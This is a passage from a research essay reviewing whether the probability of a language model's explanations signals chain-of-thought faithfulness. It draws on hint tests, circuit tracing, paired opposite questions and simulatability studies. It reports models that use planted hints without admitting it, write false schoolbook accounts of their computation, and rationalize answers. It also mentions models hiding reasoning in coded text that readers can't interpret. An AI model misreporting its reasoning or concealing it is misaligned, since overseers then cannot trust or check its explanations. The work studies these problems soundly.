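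The conclusion doesn't follow even if the model relies heavily on its chains. After writing a chain, the model computes the answer from the tokens in its context, and this computation is the same whether those tokens had a probability of one in three or one in a billion. The answer has the distribution $p(y \mid x, e)$, which doesn't contain $p(e \mid x)$. A rare chain can therefore determine the answer as completely as a common one, so a chain's frequency shows how typical it is of the model's writing but not what causal role it plays.

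Two models can even assign identical probabilities to their chains but use them differently. Suppose the task is to double a number and then add one. Given 3, both models write 6 and then 7, but one calculates 7 from the written 6, while the other calculates it directly from the 3. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls these stepwise and skip-step reasoning, and counts only stepwise reasoning as faithful. If both models always write the correct numbers, no measure based on $p(e \mid x)$ can distinguish them. Their answers differ only when someone changes the intermediate number. If 8 replaces 6, the stepwise model answers 9 and the skip-step model still answers 7.

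*Thought Branches* (2025) gives the sampling argument some support. In decision-making tasks, interventions using text that the model hadn't generated had small and unstable effects compared with resampling from the model. Perhaps text that a model would be unlikely to generate has less influence on it. However, the comparison was between outside text and the model's own samples, so it doesn't show whether the model's rare samples also have less influence.

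*Thought Branches* also argues that a single chain is a poor basis for understanding a model, because the model defines a distribution over many chains. The method is to keep a chain up to some point, resample the rest many times, and see how the outcomes change. Frequency matters in this kind of study because the subject is the model's general behavior on a prompt. If 80 of 100 chains contain an argument from the question, the model usually writes such an argument, but this doesn't show that the question usually decides the answer. *Thought Branches* reports that a hint can affect the output without being mentioned in the chain, through a subtle and cumulative influence on the reasoning. In the exam example, the note could make the textbook argument for B more probable in this way, and the argument would then be frequent because of a note it doesn't mention.

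### Hidden reasoning

When a model answers without writing any reasoning, a researcher might still ask which line of reasoning probably led to the answer. This treats the reasoning as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, describe chains of thought in this way. One of their examples begins with "The cat was hungry" and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The missing middle is "She ate a mouse." A good middle sentence has to be a likely continuation of the beginning and also make the ending likely. The corresponding argument about explanations is:

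1. The model's answer came from some line of reasoning, which it may not have written down.
2. The model's probabilities for written text show how likely each line of reasoning is after the prompt, and how likely each is to lead to the answer.
3. Bayes' theorem combines these into the probability of each line of reasoning given the answer.
4. Therefore, the explanation with the highest probability given the answer is the one most likely to describe how the model reached it.

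In symbols, step 3 is

$$p(e \mid x, y) = \frac{p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e)}{\sum_{e'} p(e' \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e')}$$

The denominator is the same for every explanation, so $p(e \mid x, y)$ is proportional to $p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, e)$. The table below gives an invented example with two explanations, A and B, and a third row for everything else the model might write.

| Explanation | $p(e \mid x)$ | $p(y \mid x, e)$ | Product | $p(e \mid x, y)$ |
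|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| The rest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. B leads to the answer more reliably than A, but A is still the better guess because the model is six times as likely to reason that way to begin with.

This derivation uses $p(e \mid x)$, but it doesn't support ranking explanations by $p(e \mid x)$ alone. If A led to the answer only 5% of the time, its product would fall to 0.03 and its final probability to 0.17, while B's final probability would rise to 0.50. The derivation doesn't support ranking by perplexity either, because Bayes' theorem uses the joint probability of the whole text, with no correction for length.

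Researchers who apply this framework sometimes correct for length for practical reasons. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the probabilities that two models give to the same reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. Each probability is a product over all those tokens, so the ratio between them varies wildly. They use the geometric mean of the per-token ratios instead, and accept that this introduces some bias. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) also divides by length when it uses sampled reasoning to choose between answers. These corrections may work well for finding right answers, but they weaken the claim that the resulting score is a probability that the model reasoned in a certain way.

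The order of the text also matters. The formula combines probabilities for reasoning that comes before the answer, while a researcher would normally score a post-hoc explanation after it. The two figures would agree if the language model's probabilities were consistent across different orders of text, but nothing guarantees that they are. Hu and colleagues note that the probability given by the formula is easy to evaluate up to a constant but hard to sample from, and they train a language model to approximate it.

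A larger problem is that premise 2 takes probabilities from cases where the model writes reasoning and then answers, and applies them to an answer the model gave without writing any reasoning. The argument therefore needs the further premise that an answer given without written reasoning comes from the same process as an answer given with it.

Zhou and colleagues make the relevant distinction in their notation. The probability of an answer summed over all the reasoning the model might write is

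$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

where $z$ is the written reasoning. They point out that this differs from the model's "non-thinking probability", which is the probability it gives to $y$ when it answers immediately. In the table, the sum is 0.45. If the model gave the same answer 90% of the time when it had to answer immediately, it could not be choosing among A, B and the rest with the probabilities shown. A match at 45% would be compatible with the further premise, though two quite different processes can give an answer with the same frequency.

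The sum also covers only texts. An immediate answer might come from a memorized association, or from a tendency to copy whichever letter appeared in a note, without anything resembling an argument. The 0.67 for explanation A would then be its share of the probability among the explanations included in the sum, all of which could be wrong.

The literature on latent reasoning doesn't need the further premise, because it aims to train models that answer correctly. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) samples reasoning that is consistent with both the model's prior probabilities and the known answer, and trains the model on it. It defines the probability of an answer given the reasoning as depending only on those two texts, not on the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 10.9 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on one classification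 task with ten labeled examples. Neither the 2023 method nor this accuracy gain requires the sampled reasoning to match what a model does when it answers immediately.

Sampling reasoning to fit a known answer is a good way to produce rationalizations. Zhou and colleagues train a second model that is given the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning likely to lead to it. The method rewards text that is natural to write and makes the answer likely, and the textbook argument for B meets both criteria very well.

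A different kind of experiment tests the link between written and internal reasoning more directly. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) modifies a model's parameters so that it unlearns a step of its written reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. A change suggests that the answer depended on the information in that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer. The paper therefore treats the rate of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness. An experiment like this could support the further premise for particular questions, but the evidence would come from the intervention, not from the explanation's probability.

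### Self-knowledge

The self-knowledge argument is that a model may be a better witness to its own reasoning than anyone else is.

1. A model has some information about how it reaches its answers that an outside observer lacks.
2. This information affects what the model says about itself, and so affects the probabilities it gives to different explanations.
3. Therefore, an explanation to which the model gives a high probability is more likely to be faithful.

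The best evidence for premise 1 is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. Suppose a model says a patient probably has heart disease because of his age. If the explanation is faithful, an observer can expect the diagnosis to change for a much younger patient with otherwise similar results.

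In their experiment, a reference model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar question and guesses what the reference model will answer. The predictor always sees the original question and answer, and it guesses once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers define Normalized Simulatability Gain as

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

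where Acc is the share of correct guesses. A score of 1 means that explanations make the predictor's guesses perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead. For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This is a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, so the NSG is 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, income, employee turnover and self-driving car dilemmas. For six of the datasets, the similar question was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. They built the pairs of car dilemmas separately. Every model had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

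The results behind these averages vary widely. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. For roughly 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, although some predictors may have guessed wrongly without them too.

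A positive NSG doesn't by itself establish that models have special information about themselves, because any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. The predictors also often predicted a different answer to the second question when the reference model gave the same one. For the predictor gpt-oss-20b, this error occurred in 35.4% of such cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the predictor's bias.

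To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. They used the top three models from each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved. The table gives the NSG for each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
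|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically significant in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors guessed correctly when given the model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's.

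A model could have this advantage because it can see the reasoning it wrote before its explanation. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write such reasoning. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that a model might examine its own processing or might have learned facts about itself during training. Premise 1 is plausible in either case.

However, the advantage is small. Explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the NSG that a model's own explanations did. Any capable model that sees the same question and answer can apparently supply most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction. If self-knowledge contributes so little to the content of explanations, it may also have little effect on their probabilities, and length, style and familiar phrasing could easily hide that effect.

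The experiment also doesn't test premise 2. Mayne and colleagues used one sampled explanation for each input and didn't measure its perplexity. Their results show that the explanations models usually write carry some information, but not that more probable explanations carry more. A direct test would sample many explanations of the same answer from one model and check whether those with lower perplexity give larger gains.

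If someone ran that test, the explained model would probably be a better scorer than its base model. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of Olmo 3 training. It was flat or fell during the stages that produced the base model, then rose through post-training, reaching 34.3% for the final version of the largest reasoning model. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that a model's ability to explain its own answers comes partly from post-training, and a base model's probabilities can't reflect what the model learns later.

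### Stability

The stability argument compares a model explaining itself to a witness. A witness who invents a story may change it from one telling to the next because, unlike a truthful witness, they have no facts to return to.

1. If a settled process produces an answer, an explanation that describes the process will come out much the same each time.
2. An invented explanation has no such anchor, so it will vary more.
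3. If a model's explanations vary little, most of its probability goes to a few of them, and those have low perplexity.
4. Therefore, an explanation with low perplexity is more likely to be faithful.

Premise 3 is roughly right if we count all phrasings of the same reason together, but "settled" can describe a model's answer, its explanation, or the process that leads from the prompt to the answer. Perplexity measures only how settled the explanation is. A model that always answers B may reach that answer through different processes on different runs and still give the same explanation every time.

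Some findings connect confidence with faithfulness, though none is about the perplexity of the explanation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more confident explanations tended to be more faithful on four of five datasets. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the larger models' self-reported confidence also tended to rise with faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports a mixed result: unfaithfulness at the answer step rises with uncertainty about the answer, but unfaithfulness across the whole chain has no clear relation to that uncertainty.

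Mayne and colleagues also have data on whether models that behave consistently explain themselves faithfully. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make its answers fully predictable. The researchers therefore sampled many answers from two of their models and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. The ideal score was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B, compared with an actual score of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. By these figures, inconsistency accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest arose either because the explanations failed to convey behavior that was consistent enough to predict, or because the predictors failed to make full use of the explanations.

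Question difficulty complicates premise 1. Shen and colleagues report higher rates of unfaithfulness on both very easy and very hard problems. They attribute the unfaithfulness on easy problems to reasoning written to justify an answer the model already had, yet one would expect the process to be most settled on easy questions. On their logic dataset, however, the unfaithfulness rate was 18% for easy questions and 38% for hard ones, which fits the stability argument better.

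Contrary to premise 2, an invented explanation can also be stable. The textbook argument for B, for example, is available in the same form every time the question comes up. A model that follows the note and gives this argument on every run is consistent in both its answer and its explanation.

Conversely, a faithful explanation is likely to be improbable when the model's process is unsettled. It would have to include the uncertainty, for example by saying that two considerations conflicted and the choice between them was close. Sun describes a fact-checking method that generates such explanations, which name the sources of the model's uncertainty, but models rarely write them unprompted. Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that reported the uncertainty behind an inconsistent answer, and *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models often word their answers decisively even when they are very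 uncertain.

### Premises that the arguments share

All four arguments assume that words can express the process behind an answer and that an adequate description is among the explanations the model might give. These assumptions are most doubtful when a model answers immediately, because the process may have no natural description in words.

These arguments also assume that the probability a model assigns to an explanation depends on the process that produced the answer. The sampling argument assumes this because the chain enters the model's context, and the hidden-reasoning argument because written and unwritten reasoning are supposed to work in the same way. The self-knowledge and stability arguments assume that the process influences what the model later says about it. In each case, the effect must be strong enough to detect despite other influences on probability, including how people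 usually explain similar answers.

The remaining assumption is that unfaithful explanations are less probable than faithful ones. The likelihood ratio depends on both groups, but the arguments mostly give reasons for faithful explanations to be probable. Only the stability argument has a premise directly about unfaithful ones, which is that invented explanations vary more. Suppose self-knowledge raises the share of faithful explanations with low perplexity from 50% to 60%. If 70% of unfaithful explanations also have low perplexity, because they consist of familiar arguments, the ratio is 0.86. Low perplexity would then reduce confidence that an explanation is faithful from two thirds to about 63%, even though the self-knowledge is real and makes faithful explanations more probable.

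## Probable explanations that are unfaithful, and faithful ones that are improbable

Unfaithful explanations may well be at least as probable as faithful ones, because a language model may give the highest probability to the explanation people usually offer, regardless of how it computed its answer. To check this, researchers need evidence of what caused an answer that is independent of the explanation. They have gathered such evidence by tracing a model's internal activity, asking the same question in opposite forms, and planting hints in prompts. These experiments measured faithfulness rather than perplexity, so researchers usually have to infer how probable the explanations were.

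### The schoolbook account of addition

The clearest case is an addition problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Circuit tracing splits a model's internal activity into interpretable components and maps how they affect one another and the output. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while a parallel one used the 6 and the 9 to fix the last digit as 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

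Carrying is the method that schools teach and textbooks describe, so we would expect this explanation if the model's distribution over explanations follows human writing. The explanation probably has low perplexity, because the method is common in print and the model wrote the explanation itself. The model may have answered a slightly different question, since "how did you get that?" is normally a request for a method the listener can use. This would make the reply more reasonable, but it would still describe a procedure that the model hadn't followed.

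Other models also seem to add in ways that nobody teaches. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examines three mid-sized models and concludes that they represent numbers as points on a helix. To add two numbers, a model combines their helices into the helix of the sum, which the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. The paper supports this with interventions on the models' internal activity. A faithful explanation of such a sum would have to mention rotations or helices, which almost never appear in human explanations of addition, so it would probably have a high perplexity even if the model could give it.

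The forum page for *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language post on the same research, describes a related case in which Claude settles on the answer to a maths problem first and then finds steps that lead to it. The steps look like a normal calculation.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Addition is unusual because it has one standard explanation that everybody learns. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary factual questions. The dataset contained 7,400 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 37 properties, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Only one question in each pair should get a yes. Each model wrote ten chains of thought for every question.

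Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both questions in a pair. For one pair about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said yes 25 times out of 25, and 23 times out of 25 when the films were swapped. The release dates it gave for the same film ranged from 1987 to 2013, and further checks showed that it didn't know the real date.

To exclude random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

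- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The question with the lower accuracy was one where the lean pushed towards the wrong answer.

Rates among the main models ranged from 3.2% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version of the paper reports much lower rates for most frontier models, so the design and the individual cases are more informative than these percentages.

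If accuracy differs by 50 points, as in the first condition, the model correctly answers the question it does worse on at most half the time. At least half of its chains on that question therefore fail to reach the right answer, so they can't be rare accidents. The accuracy gap shows how often this kind of chain appears but doesn't determine the perplexity of any single one.

Perplexity might still catch some of these chains. If a model invents a different release date on each run, its probability must be spread over many dates, so the tokens of any one date can't all be highly probable. This fits the idea that invented explanations vary more than true ones. However, a date takes up only a few tokens, and perplexity averages over the whole chain. Other chains used a city's smaller "city proper" area to argue that it was the smaller city, and switched to a larger measurement to argue the opposite.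 These would be even harder to detect, because either measurement is a normal thing to write.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer. In that case the chain would be mistaken but faithful. But they also found that the leanings applied to whole types of question, and that they could partly read the leaning from the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. This makes rationalization likely in many cases, though the leaning was only partly readable, so both explanations remain possible. Some pairs look more like an error in the last step than an invented argument. In 84.4% of the pairs they labeled by hand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, the model gave the same reasoning for both questions but didn't reverse its yes or no.

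Using a base model as the scorer would probably not solve the problem. The base model Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate of unfaithful pairs (15.6%) than the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B (12.4%), so the tendency doesn't seem to come from post-training alone. However, the base model's prompt contained worked examples written by Llama 3.3 70B.

One kind of unfaithfulness in the same study supports the likelihood assumption. On a school maths problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which holds only if y is zero. It later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 and reached the right answer without mentioning a correction. The answer must have come from a calculation that the first equation doesn't describe. An equation like that is probably surprising, so the unfaithful line here may well be the improbable one.

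### Planted hints

Nobody knows exactly why a model leans towards yes on questions about films. Hint tests avoid this problem because the experimenter supplies the cause, as in the example of the exam question and the note. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased prompts by, for example, arranging the answers in worked examples in a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the feature that caused the shift.

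Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from two exam-style benchmarks, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All the hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as effective if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought presented the hint as something its conclusion depended on, rather than just noting that the hint was in the prompt.

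By this measure, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint. The table compares the Sonnet judge with a second method, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Effective cases | Acknowledged (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged (keywords, then panel) |
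|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The hint that reordered the options is missing because the text-based methods can't assess it properly.

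How often chains acknowledge the professor hint depends heavily on the definition of acknowledgment. Nearly every chain referred to the professor in some way, but the Sonnet judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young writes that the ranking of models is stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, and they apply to models released by early 2026. Still, under either method a sizable minority of chains don't acknowledge the hint that changed the answer.

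Young didn't measure perplexity, but all the models ran at a temperature of zero (provided the hosting services applied the setting), so they always picked their most probable token. The chains should therefore have had low perplexity under the models that wrote them, including the 3,115 that didn't acknowledge the hint. This is a problem for the strong form of the likelihood assumption, in which low perplexity works as a test of faithfulness. It doesn't affect the weak form, because the 7,161 chains that did acknowledge the hint were generated the same way and should have had low perplexity too.

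Reasoning models write a thinking trace and then a final response for the user, and comparing the two gives more direct evidence that explanations follow conventions. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Both texts concern the same answer, so the hint's effect on it was the same, and the probability of mentioning the hint must depend heavily on the kind of text the model is writing. Young interprets the difference as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final responses are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. On either interpretation, a low probability of mentioning the hint in the final response is very weak evidence about whether the model used it.

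Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found another large contrast on logic puzzles. Young reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in their experiment but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints may go unmentioned because the model can also defend the answers they point to with an ordinary argument. Showing that a helpful hint made a difference is also harder, since the model might have found the answer anyway.

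### How often a fuller explanation appears

A single chain of thought from each prompt can't show whether a model never mentions a hint or only mentions it occasionally. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) therefore sampled many chains. They mainly used three small models, two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B, with three datasets of multi-step reasoning questions. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag containing the answer, or black squares next to the suggested option.

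They began with greedy decoding, which is the same as a temperature of zero. Among the chains that led to the hinted answer, at least 80% failed to mention the hint in every setting, and with the tag or the black squares nearly all of them did. They then sampled 128 chains per question at each model's default settings and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. From these they calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions the hint. If n chains remain for a question and c of them mention the hint, then

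$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The score is the fraction of possible selections of k chains in which no chain mentions the hint. For example, if one of four chains mentions the hint and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs lack the mention, so the score is 0.5.

The score can be high even if mentions are rare. If each sample has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples is

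$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached almost 0.9 at 16 samples. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, it would be about 13% per sample. So the model could give the fuller explanation for most questions, but usually didn't. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference with the tag or the black squares. Qwen3 32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with more samples for all three kinds of hint.

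These results suggest that many fuller explanations are among a model's less frequent outputs. Someone who grouped explanations by the reason they give, then ranked the groups by frequency, would usually prefer one that leaves out the professor. But a fuller explanation can be rare without having a noticeably high perplexity. Suppose two chains of 200 tokens differ at only one important point, where the model either continues with the usual argument (probability 0.9) or mentions the professor (probability 0.1). If the remaining tokens are equally predictable, the chain with the professor is nine times less probable as a whole, but its perplexity is only about 1% higher, for instance 2.02 instead of 2.00. Its perplexity could even be lower, because after mentioning the professor the model can copy the next words from the prompt.

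The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to decide whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Measured against their own labels, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so only about a third of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it missed about two thirds of those that did. It agreed with their labels on 80% of chains overall. If all three figures describe the same sample, the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the chains that didn't mention the hint. At that rate, a model that never mentioned the hint would get a faithful@16 of about 0.83. The judge can't have made this many errors everywhere, or the scores for the tag and the black squares would have risen too. But false flags could account for a good part of Gemma's 0.9, while missed mentions would have lowered the score. The claim that fuller explanations exist among the rarer samples is better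 supported than any estimate of how many there are.

Zaman and Srivastava infer from the rising scores that the chains were incomplete, not unfaithful. They argue that random faithfulness wouldn't produce a steady increase. This seems wrong, because faithful@k rises with k whenever some but not all of the chains mention the hint, as the 10% example shows. They also argue that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But a mention rate of 0.1% gives a score of only 3% at 32 samples, so a flat curve may reflect a very low rate. The scores measure how often models mention a hint, so they can't be used to determine whether the remaining chains are unfaithful.

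### Useful text that is hard to read

A chain of thought could also contribute to an answer without being a readable account of it. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay about chain-of-thought (CoT) research, gives the extreme example of a model that writes a long row of dots in place of reasoning. Models don't normally benefit from this, but they can with special training. The essay also cites a 2023 paper by Roger and Greenblatt, which showed that models can hide reasoning in text using a code that human readers can't interpret.

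Neither example is a clear case of a faithful but improbable explanation. A row of dots describes nothing, and its repetition would give it very low perplexity under almost any scorer. Coded text might have high perplexity under an unrelated scorer, but a model that has learned the code would give it a high probability. If the code is embedded in ordinary sentences, its perplexity might be unremarkable even under an unrelated scorer. Text can therefore be hard to read without being improbable, and the model being explained may be the scorer least likely to assign it high perplexity. Because both examples depend on deliberate training or encoding, they are weak evidence about how often ordinary chains of thought work this way.

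### Whether leaving out a cause makes an explanation unfaithful

Most of the evidence from hint tests depends on treating a chain as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reject this because they think a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since every explanation has to leave things out. The essay on CoT unfaithfulness makes a similar point about people, who also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, partly because they aren't aware of all of them.

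Zaman and Srivastava support their view by testing whether the answer depended on the chain. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. Among the chains that hadn't mentioned the hint, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. In another, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could evaluate contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

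They also separated the effect of the hint itself from its effect through the chain. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains that the model wrote in each case. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

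To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the old chain. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out and insert the chain that the model wrote when given the hint. In the exam example, the indirect effect is measured by removing the note, keeping the textbook argument for B, and checking whether B is still more probable than it was before the note was added. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the tag and generally smaller with the black squares.

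This is good evidence that the chains affected the answer, but weaker evidence that they explained it, because an argument for B should make B more probable for almost any model given it, whatever caused someone to write it. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, the chains have causal faithfulness, but their explanatory faithfulness is still in question.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also separates these questions. In one of its tests, the chain is cut short after each sentence and the model has to answer from there. If the answer has stopped changing, the later sentences are probably post-hoc, meaning the model reached its conclusion before writing them. But the paper notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

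Other researchers take a harsher view of the same literature. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that written chains often diverge from the hidden computation and misrepresent how models reach their conclusions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets Turpin and colleagues' results as suggesting that chains of thought often contain false claims about a model's reasons. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, not that every chain is faithful.

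The disagreement is about what a reader may reasonably conclude from an explanation. If the model's explanation is that only B satisfies both conditions in the question, most readers will expect it to answer B with or without the note. Without the note it would answer D, so the explanation misleads them about what decided the answer. If the note had only raised the probability of B from 90% to 95%, omitting it from the explanation would be harmless. It therefore seems best to judge an omission by how much the missing factor affected the answer. In hint tests the effect is usually large, because researchers select the cases in which the hint changed the answer.

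The choice between these views affects whether probability looks like evidence of faithfulness. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 chains that led to the hinted answer.

| Chain of thought | Number | Number with low perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the note | 20 | 8 |
| Omits the note, but the answer depends on the chain | 50 | 35 |
| Omits the note, and the answer doesn't depend on the chain | 30 | 15 |

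If only chains that mention the note count as faithful, 40% of the faithful chains and 62.5% of the unfaithful ones have low perplexity. The likelihood ratio is 0.64, so low perplexity is evidence against faithfulness. If chains that the answer depends on also count as faithful, 61% of the faithful chains and 50% of the unfaithful ones have low perplexity, and the ratio is 1.23. The texts and their perplexities are the same in both calculations. The incompleteness reply can therefore support the weak form of the likelihood assumption in a case like this, but only if a faithful explanation doesn't have to name the decisive cause.

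The reply fails when an explanation is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1, which its circuits hadn't done, so its explanation was false and not just incomplete. A film can't have come out in both 1987 and 2013. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also mentions earlier research in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. These explanations would be unfaithful under either definition, and at least the one about carrying is so conventional that its perplexity is probably low.

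## Tests of perplexity and confidence against faithfulness labels

The benchmark by Shen and colleagues contains the most direct test of the likelihood assumption, because it compares perplexity with human judgements of which chains of thought are faithful. Perplexity predicted those judgements about as well as guessing. However, the human labels have problems, and other studies have found that a model's confidence correlates with faithfulness under some measures.

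### Perplexity as a detector

Shen and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three datasets: LogicQA (logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam), TruthfulQA (factual questions that invite common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra word problems). They added 78 biomedical questions (HLE-Bio) from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote chains of thought for these questions, and two annotators labelled the chains.

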